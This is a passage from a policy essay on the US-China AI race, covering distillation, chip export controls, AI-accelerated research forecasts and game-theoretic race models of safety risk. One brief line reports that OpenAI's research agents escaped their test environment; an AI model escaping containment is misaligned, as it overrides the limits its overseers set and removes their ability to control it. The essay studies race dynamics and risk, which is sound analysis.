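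Researchers who can invent such methods would keep making progress if American releases stopped. But both inventions mainly save computing power, so they are weaker evidence that DeepSeek could have found the next big advance by itself. Amodei said in early 2025 that DeepSeek's work contained important innovations but fit an existing trend of the cost of a given level of capability falling about fourfold each year. Anthropic argued in 2026 that Chinese innovations had not made up for a shortage of chips, and that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping both distillation and evasion of its chip controls. That forecast combines the two measures, so it does not show how much of the lead would come from stopping distillation.

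On the available evidence, Chinese companies would probably progress more slowly without new American models to learn from, but no one has shown by how much.

American companies could also slow their public releases without slowing their internal research. *America First* suggests that this would hold back Chinese developers while preserving the American lead. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use. But holding models back reduces sales and does not prevent accidents during research, such as when OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment.

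Leading companies could reduce the danger from new systems by slowing research while still selling existing models, but followers could use those models to close much of the gap. If the leaders instead kept up their research and released fewer of the resulting models, the unreleased ones would become a more tempting target for theft.

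## What followers cannot copy: chips and AI-assisted research

A company that stole an unreleased model would still need advanced chips to run it, and many more to train a successor. Chips are hard to steal in useful numbers, and studying a finished chip reveals little about how to manufacture it. Chips are the best-established reason to expect a lead in AI to last. The leader's own models may also protect its lead, because they now do part of its research.

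### Why advanced chips are hard to make

Only a few companies design the chips that train frontier models. Nvidia sells the most, AMD competes with it, and Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centers. None of them runs a chip factory, so they order most of their advanced chips from one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC buys its most important machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

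Those machines print circuits with light. ASML is the only company that sells machines using extreme ultraviolet light, whose wavelength of 13.5 nanometers (billionths of a meter) is short enough to draw very fine lines in a single exposure. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 193 nanometers. A factory can print fine lines with them by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra exposure takes time and can spoil chips. The Dutch government does not let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China.

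AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. Anthropic argues in its May 2026 paper that China cannot make this memory at scale. A Chinese chipmaker therefore has to solve several problems at once that each took foreign companies decades. The Soviet Union faced a similar problem in the 1940s, when spies supplied the design of the atomic bomb but the mines and reactors took years to build.

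Chinese manufacturers have still done better than American officials expected. In September 2023 Huawei was selling a phone with a 7-nanometer processor made by the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of American export controls from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the controls had set their limit at 14 or 16 nanometers, which are older generations of chip technology.

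### How much compute each side has

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75 percent, and China about 15 percent, of the computing power in the AI supercomputers its survey had found worldwide. The survey missed many machines. It also classified supercomputers by location, so a data center in Malaysia with a Chinese customer did not count as Chinese.

According to a newer analysis of product plans, which Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The ratio could fall even if Huawei's output grows. For example, it would drop from 4 percent to 2 if Nvidia tripled its output while Huawei increased its own by half. The comparison leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design, which add to the American total. It also leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and the American chips that Chinese companies buy,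 smuggle or rent.

Anthropic cites another study, which estimates that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls. Amodei estimates that the cost of a given capability falls fourfold each year. At that rate, a developer with one-eleventh of the leader's compute could build the leader's current model after roughly 21 months (log 11 / log 4 ≈ 1.73 years).

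Chinese models have usually trailed by only four to seven months, less than the elevenfold figure would suggest. This is partly because that figure assumes controls that were not yet in force, and partly because American compute is split among several rivals, which use much of it to serve customers. Chinese inventions, distillation, and access to American chips by other routes probably explain the rest of the difference.

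The shortage is still visible. In July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within days of launching Kimi K3 because it lacked the compute to meet demand, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026). *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company was planning a much larger model, Kimi K4, and wanted more of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips for it. American rules are supposed to keep those chips out of China.

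### Export controls since 2022

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* described one aim as strangling the Chinese AI industry by denying it high-end chips. The first rule had gaps. A developer could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, though very inefficiently. The rule also relied on how fast chips exchange data with one another, which a manufacturer could understate or let customers adjust after the sale.

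The US government tightened the rules in October 2023. The research firm Rhodium Group called this a bet that time and innovation were on America's side, even as China hurried to replace American technology.

In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a worldwide licensing system, which the Trump administration declined to enforce. A year later, the Commerce Department began judging sales of some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warned that H200 sales would help China develop better frontier models.

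Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. For nearly twenty years, the US government had not counted cloud computing sales as exports, according to the legal news site Mondaq. A Chinese company could therefore use chips in a Malaysian data center even if nobody could legally ship those chips to it. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia. Smuggling also continued. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to restrict remote access to chips, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

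In November the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to chips without waiting for Congress. BIS (2026), the department's export control bureau, said the rule would stop companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on shipping chips. Under the rule, which took effect on November 19, an exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

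The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. That equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022. Frontier developers use many thousands of chips. Linked data centers count together, so a customer cannot stay under the limit by splitting its work among them. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license.

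Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, people familiar with the matter told Reuters, whose report ran in The Business Times. One of them said the restrictions could also push Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later. These are anonymous accounts of what the companies expect, and the rule had been in force for only a week.

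Moonshot's lag grows between releases, so releasing a model every twelve months instead of every six would add three months to its average lag, even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before. Other Chinese companies could release models in the meantime, unless the rule slowed them too.

The leaders may gain some of the compute their followers lose. The Business Times reported that Asian data centers were looking for American customers to replace Chinese demand, and that the rental price of an Nvidia B300 chip had fallen by 7 percent since the end of October.

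### A longer lead or faster substitutes

Anthropic argues that Chinese developers have talent, cheap energy and plenty of data but lack chips. Executives at leading Chinese labs have named the shortage of compute as a main obstacle. One executive at a Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's progress toward self-sufficiency. Anthropic adds that Beijing's ambition to replace American chips did not come from export controls, since its big chip subsidies began years earlier.

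It also argues that better algorithms cannot make up for a lack of chips indefinitely. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a lab with more chips can run more experiments and find more improvements. Anthropic would benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors ran short of chips, but the argument fits what Moonshot itself reportedly expects.

William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, described the opposite danger in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. Buyers who cannot get American technology switch to alternatives, which gives other countries a reason to develop them. American companies also lose sales that would have paid for their next products. Reinsch does not recommend selling freely either, because a capable rival would end up with the technology. He thinks it has always been better to advance faster than to hold rivals back. He was writing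 about controls on Anthropic's own models, but his examples include chips and chipmaking machines.

In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, political scientist Jeffrey Ding warns that controls may lead China to develop an independent chip industry faster and reorganize its supply chains so that later controls have no effect. These drawbacks matter more if AI takes a decade or longer to change the balance of power. Ding expects that change to be slow because his research found that electricity and other general-purpose technologies took decades to transform economies and armies.

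Much of the dispute is therefore about timing. Suppose controls halve China's compute until 2032 but also bring Chinese self-sufficiency forward from 2038 to 2032. The controls help the United States if the contest is decided before 2032, but may hurt it if the contest is decided later. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028. If so, a Chinese chip industry that matures in the 2030s comes too late. If transformative AI arrives ten years later than that, Ding's objection becomes much stronger.

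Nobody can observe how fast Chinese chip production would have grown without controls, but some evidence would narrow the disagreement. If Huawei's output in 2027 is well above 2 percent of Nvidia's, China is replacing American chips faster than Anthropic's source predicted. The relaxation of controls in January 2026 could show whether they were the main cause of Chinese investment in domestic chips. If they were, companies that gained access to H200s should have reduced that investment. If those companies kept investing at the same rate, they probably wanted independence anyway.

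The effect of the November rule will be hard to isolate because American companies tightened their defenses against distillation at the same time. ByteDance is the clearest test case because it reportedly trains its best models on American chips in Southeast Asia and does not distill rivals' models. If it falls further behind after the February deadline, the most likely reason is a shortage of chips.

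### How a lead could feed itself

AI research is a cycle. Researchers think of a possible improvement, write the code, test it on a small scale, study the results and put whatever works into the next large model. AI models can now help with most of these steps. If a better model speeds up its developer's research, the developer gets the next model sooner, and that one speeds up the research further. A follower with a weaker model gets less help in each cycle.

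The gain depends heavily on the steps AI cannot do. Suppose AI makes 80 percent of the work ten times as fast and leaves the other 20 percent unchanged. The whole job then takes 28 percent of the time it used to (20 percent plus a tenth of 80 percent), so it goes 3.6 times as fast. Even if the automated part took no time, the whole job would go only five times as fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

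By mid-August, OpenAI's research agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they ran for less time in total than the staff worked. But running time is a poor measure of value, and people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents also did very little high-level planning.

In November OpenAI published a follow-up report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*. Agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75 percent of the time at writing complex code for running finished models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, up from just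 over $600 in August, and the heaviest users reached $23,000. A developer short of chips would struggle to give its researchers that much AI.

### How much faster research has become

OpenAI's figures mostly describe activity. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, tried to measure progress for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed employees and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

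The estimate is uncertain. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from other developers, the figure was 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

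Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks knowing how it uses AI in research would help its rivals.

Public scores give some independent support. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 162.5 in early June to 174 in early November, a rate of about 27 points a year, nearly twice the average of 14. But five months is a short period, and comparing two record scores can exaggerate the trend.

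In November, five months after its report *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The threshold requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

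Cotra also worked out how much AI must be helping individual researchers. Capability grows through more training compute and better software, and AI assistance mainly speeds up the software. If each had contributed half of the earlier growth, software progress would have to become three times as fast to double the overall growth rate, or 2.5 times as fast if software had contributed two thirds. She allows for a range of two to three times.

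Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that software progress is proportional to the square root of research labor multiplied by experiment compute. With the same compute, making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor. She raises the estimate to about ten times because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally put the benefit from internal models at about twelve times. The two figures are close, but both are rough, and people often misjudge how much a tool speeds up their own work.

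### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts sharply after METR's report. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), every author expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. They define such a researcher as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, the author with the shortest timelines, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

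They calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, which is roughly AI's share of METR's doubling if that share is 80 percent. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
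| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speedup per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use only those runs of the group's full model that match a 1.7-fold speedup now | February 2027 |

Most of the methods behind these dates depend on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic, so the dates' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. If Anthropic's acceleration is closer to 1.3, most of the dates would be later.

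The group was too optimistic about speed in 2025 and then too cautious in 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress had been about 65 percent as fast as in the group's scenario, a figure the pair later raised to 75 percent. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes in August. At that time, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup of at least 1.7 by November.

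Epoch AI has warned that faster progress on benchmarks may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to check. Choosing which research to pursue is one such task. OpenAI's agents do little of this planning, and they could become much better at coding and still leave the slowest decisions to people.

### When a lead grows by itself

A lead grows by itself only if each extra month of lead speeds up the leader through this feedback more than it speeds up the follower through copying. In the gap equation, this means that feedback, r, exceeds leakage, d. Speeding up everyone's research equally would not lengthen the lead in months.

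The forecasts give a rough idea of how strong the feedback could be. In one calculation, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. In November, a follower whose models and methods were six months old would get only the May speedup. A leader with otherwise equal resources would advance about 40 percent faster, and the follower would have to make up that difference by copying.

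But followers can also use other companies' models. Z.ai and Alibaba used Claude for parts of their research, and anyone can download an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier. Only the leader can use the models it keeps to itself, so its advantage depends on how much better they are than the ones it sells, and on how well it secures them and its training methods. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher built in the near future, and perhaps the model itself.

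A thief with few chips could make only limited use of what it stole. In Cotra's model, if two countries had equally good human researchers but one had 11 times as much compute, that country's research would go about 3.3 times as fast (the square root of 11). If AI did all the research, the country with more chips could also run 11 times as many AI researchers, and its research would go 11 times as fast. The model is crude, and no single company controls a country's chips, but it suggests that a shortage of chips slows research more when the research is automated. If so, export controls and AI-assisted research each increase the other's effect on the lead.

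Between companies with similar amounts of compute, the limit on experiments makes a runaway lead less likely. A company that quadruples its research labor without adding chips only doubles its software progress. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks shrink.

Diminishing returns could also stop the feedback. Suppose AI works twice as fast each time its research ability doubles. If the next doubling requires three times as much work as the last, it will take one and a half times as long, and progress will slow. If it requires only one and a half times as much work, it will take three quarters as long, and progress will speed up. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Either way, diminishing returns favor the follower, because it can look for improvements it knows exist while the leader has to find new ones.

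Some steps take time no matter how fast the researchers think. Large training runs can last for months, and new chip factories take years to build. Safety problems can also interrupt the work, as when OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer. Companies also have to reorganize around AI. Ding mentions a three-person OpenAI team that had AI write all the code for a product and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up its output.

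So far, faster research has not let one American company pull away from the others. OpenAI roughly matched Anthropic's November record score of 174 within days. Chinese developers have fallen further behind in points. The best American score was about 5 points above Kimi K3's in July and 12 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro's reported score in November.

That could mean the American lead is helping American labs extend it, or that the frontier is moving faster while China stays about five months behind. The date when a Chinese model reaches 174 will help show which is happening. If one does so by about April 2027, the lag will not have grown. If it takes until late 2027, the lead will have lengthened, though the new chip rule and the defenses against distillation could also explain that.

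## How the size of a lead changes risk-taking

A longer lead may make a race safer, because the leader can use part of it for testing, while a developer with a rival close behind may be tempted to skip tests. The earliest formal model of an AI race partly supports this, but in later models a close race is safer under some conditions.

### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability c, which can be anything from 0 to a maximum μ with equal probability. It chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

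c − s

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI is a success with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. At e = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum ability, μ, determines how much ability affects the outcome. When μ is small, the teams barely differ in ability, so the team that takes the most risk wins.

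If two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2 each know their own ability but not their rival's, a team of ability c chooses safety c/2 in equilibrium, where neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. A strong team has more reason to make sure its AI is safe because it will probably win, while a weak team sacrifices little by accepting danger in the unlikely case that it wins. With n teams, each chooses a safety level of s = c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

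If both abilities are public, only the gap between them matters, and the leader's safety level equals the gap divided by e, again up to 1. Suppose team A has ability 1.6, team B has 1.5, and e = 1. B has nothing to lose and would drop all its precautions to reach a score of 1.5. To stay ahead, A can choose a safety level of only 0.1, so the chance of disaster is 90 percent. If A had not known B's ability, it would have chosen 0.8, and the chance of disaster would have been 20 percent. If B's ability were 0.5 and A knew it, A could take full precautions and the risk would be zero.

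Public information therefore makes lopsided races safe and close ones very dangerous. On average, the added danger outweighs the added safety in this example. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no abilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know all abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
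| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The safest case is when teams do not know even their own ability. This can happen because AI researchers can know what resources they have without knowing how hard the problem is. Such teams all choose the same safety level, μ/(en) up to a maximum of 1. None of them can tell whether it is in a close race, and for two teams the average benefit of reducing safety is too small to justify the danger.

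A race is usually more dangerous when teams know everyone's ability than when each knows only its own, because close races are common. When abilities are private, the winner is reckless only if it is weak and every other team is weaker still. The chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/μⁿ as μ grows. When abilities are public, a close rival is enough to make the winner reckless, and the chance of having one shrinks much more slowly, in proportion to 1/μ. If both enmity and μ are low, however, public information can be safer.

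Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. More teams usually raise it, though not when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a great deal. For example, when the importance of ability (μ) is 10 and enmity (e) is 1, the risk is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five, because the best of five teams is rarely weak.

The most capable team wins in all these equilibria, so cutting corners on safety makes the winner's AI more dangerous without changing who wins. But any team that restores its precautions alone risks losing.

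The formal model is hard to apply to American AI companies because it assumes a single race with a single prize, and there is no way to convert a one-month lead into a gap in its variable c. The companies do look like the model's dangerous case, since they are nearly level and anyone can compare their public AI systems.

### Adding luck

The result about information depends on the highest score always winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, kept the rest of the model for two states but added luck. A state whose score is D higher than its rival's wins with probability

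1 / (1 + exp(−mD))

where exp is the exponential function and m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 6, a state that is 0.1 ahead wins 65 percent of the time and one that is 0.5 ahead wins 95 percent. As m increases without limit, the original model returns.

With enough luck, the comparison between public and private information reverses. In a simulation with enmity of 0.9, public information was riskier than private information only when m was above about 6. Public information is dangerous because in a near-tie, a small cut in safety decides the race. Luck makes such a cut less decisive, so nearly equal rivals quickly become more careful. When abilities are private, most of the danger comes from weak states, and a little luck hardly changes their choices.

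In both models, enmity raises the risk, and teams ignorant of their own ability are never more reckless than those that know it. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. If so, the risk should rise late in a race, when everyone knows what remains to be done and a small advantage is enough to win.

They also considered races in which the loser's precautions matter, for instance because both sides run dangerous tests. A disaster is more likely in these races, since each side gets only part of the benefit of its own care. AI development is closer to this case, because a system can also escape from a company in second place.

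Their historical example of the danger of secrecy is the supposed missile gap of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. By 1961 the United States had learned that the Soviet Union had only four such missiles to its own 40. But the United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, so the mistake can explain how the buildup started but not how large it became. The example also provides little evidence about whether a country built its missiles carelessly, because it concerns how many were built.

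### When the follower can still win

In the original model, the follower never wins in equilibrium, so it can cause harm only by pushing the leader to take more risks. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), the follower can catch up with the leader, overtake it, or gamble on the technology it already has.

Two states each have a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every period each has a fixed chance of moving up a level. A state can deploy the technology now or wait until it understands it better. Deploying the most powerful version it can build gives it the best chance of winning but also the highest risk of a disaster that harms both states. Deploying a version one level below its knowledge is safer, and at level 3 the risk disappears. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing lowers a state's payoff by e, which is less than 1.

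In one example, the leader is at level 2 and the follower is at level 1. The follower has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster each time it tries to deploy. At level 2, it could deploy something equally powerful with a 1 percent risk. A follower desperate enough to gamble at level 1 therefore becomes less dangerous when it catches up.

The follower deploys early when enmity is high and its weaker technology has a good chance of winning. If either is low, the follower waits, and the danger rises when it catches up because both sides then deploy. If both are low enough, both states wait until they reach level 3, and there is no risk whether or not they are tied. The most dangerous follower is close enough to win by cutting corners but too far behind to win otherwise. The leader may then deploy early too, to end the race before the follower causes a disaster.

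This contradicts the original model with public abilities, where a bigger gap always makes the leader more careful. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about whose system can cause harm. A long lead is reassuring if only the winner's system is dangerous, but if a follower can deploy a dangerous system of its own, the risk depends on whether the follower thinks the gamble is worthwhile.

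Copying makes this concern more serious for AI. Stafford and colleagues assume that a state's power and its understanding grow together. But a company that distills a rival's model can gain its abilities without its safeguards, so it might be close to the leader in power and further behind in safety. Still, an AI company five months behind has little reason to risk a catastrophe unless it thinks one deployment could decide the race.

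Making the technology safer can also make disaster more likely in this model. In an example with enmity of 0.3, both sides always deploy their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent the follower may hold back, and above 20 percent the leader may as well. Cutting the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make each deployment safer but raise the chance that the race ends in disaster. Further cuts would eventually bring the overall risk down again.

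### People and language models in a simulated race

The models assume players calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had people recruited online play a simple race for money. They analyzed 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. Each player ran a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

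The company that was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. Companies also earned between 0.6 and 2.4 points a round, and Unsafe always paid more. But a winner could have a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

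In a nine-round game with the 90 percent maximum, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each, and two who always chose Unsafe would expect about 7 each. But a player who chose Unsafe once against an always-Safe rival would win outright, with an expected 99 points. With the 10 percent maximum, two players who always chose Unsafe would expect 61 points each, slightly more than two who always chose Safe.

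People chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but they were not. People's appetite for risk, as measured by a choice between gambles, did not predict how they played.

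The rival's last move was a much better predictor of a player's choice. In the fullest analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 80 percent higher if the rival had just done so. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe 58 times in 100 would then choose it about 72 times.

Fernández Domingos and Han provide better evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking than for the claim in their title, that falling behind makes people reckless. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of choosing Unsafe, or a probability of roughly 65% instead of 58%. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. The relationship reversed after a player's own Unsafe move, when players who were ahead were more likely to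 choose Unsafe again. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same two-player game and compared 60 players' histories for each model with 340 human histories. Over the first five rounds, the models' share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time, and people 56 percent. Individual people differed widely in how they played, while most models stuck to a few patterns.

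Position in the race had no consistent effect on the models' choices. In games with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading. When the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, it chose Unsafe 50 percent of the time when last and 63 percent when leading. This reversal may be partly because players who often choose Unsafe move faster and so tend to be in front. GPT-5.4-nano behaved much the same in every position. Changing the executive's described attitude from the most cautious to the most daring raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

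It is also unclear how well language models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time.

These games are weak evidence of how often AI companies cut corners. The players risked a few pounds, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI disaster could harm rivals and the public. Companies also have boards, regulators and reputations, and they often don't know how far ahead a rival is. The finding most likely to apply to companies is that players tended to take risks when a rival did, since this was the clearest pattern in their choices. To check whether companies do the same, researchers would need records of how long each one tested its models before and after a rival's release.

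### Three labs in a critical period

The Armstrong model is about how careful a team is, while Gan's November 2026 model is about how fast it goes. Gan's model covers a critical period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three equally advanced labs divide their compute among customers, capability research and safety research, with the safety share fixed at 5 percent. Each lab's compute doubles every six months. A catastrophe at any lab would destroy the business of all three. The risk of catastrophe falls as the labs accumulate safety knowledge, so slower progress gives them more time to learn.

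Racing labs put half their compute into capability research and finish the period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule would set the same research share for every lab, at the level that maximizes their combined value. That share would be 0.06 percent, and the period would last 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. The labs would still reach the end of the period with such a small share because their compute would have grown nearly 3,000-fold.

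To see why labs race, consider one that could finish a month earlier. It gains 0.25 percent because money is worth more when it comes sooner. It gains another 2.5 percent because a head start improves its chance of winning the commercial prize. That makes 2.75 percent. Its speed endangers all three labs, but it counts only its own loss, which is a third of the total. It will therefore speed up as long as a month saved adds less than three times 2.75 percent, or 8.25 percent, to the cumulative hazard. In general the limit is

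Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25 percent), κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds against a rival (7.5 percent) and π is the prize as a share of the industry's final value (half). Under a common rule nobody gains a head start and the industry counts the whole loss, so the limit is just r, or 0.25 percent.

Gan attributes the difference between racing and the common rule to two causes: the contest for the prize and the risk each lab imposes on the others. The table shows what happens when he removes one or both. The 37-month figure follows from his formula for the length of the period.

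| Causes of racing still at work | Share of compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize and risk to others | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Risk to others only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the prize first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the difference between racing and the common rule. If the labs already count the harm to others, removing the prize accounts for only 39 percent of that difference. The order matters because the prize and the labs' disregard for harm to others multiply each other's effects. When labs ignore two thirds of the damage, every reason to hurry has three times the effect. Quoting the 91 percent alone would therefore be a mistake. Gan averages the two figures and attributes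 65 percent of the difference to the prize.

The speed of development and the risk of catastrophe also depend on the number of labs. Two labs would take nearly 28 months to finish, with a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, while four or five would take under 15 months, with an 81 percent chance.

Labs also go faster when safety improves, but not by enough to cancel out the benefit, which can happen in the model of Stafford and colleagues. If every lab had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, racing labs would put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, to lower the risk without slowing the race.

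### What one lab's restraint achieves

If only one lab adopts the 0.06 percent share, its two rivals reduce their research from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. Most of it comes from removing one of three sources of danger, since the chance would have fallen to about 61 percent even if the rivals had changed nothing.

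This is a modest gain, whereas the companies' argument about stopping alone tends to imply there would be none. But Gan's formulas imply that the lab that holds back would finish about four years after its rivals and that its chance of the prize would drop from one in three to about one in eighty. A milder version helps less. If one lab alone cut its research to 10 percent of compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three did the same.

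When one lab holds back, its rivals may slow down or speed up. They have less reason to hurry because that lab is less of a threat, but their better chance at the prize also encourages them to go faster. The stronger effect depends on how large the prize is relative to what each lab would earn anyway. With a smaller prize than Gan assumes, rivals could speed up slightly.

### How much rests on assumed inputs

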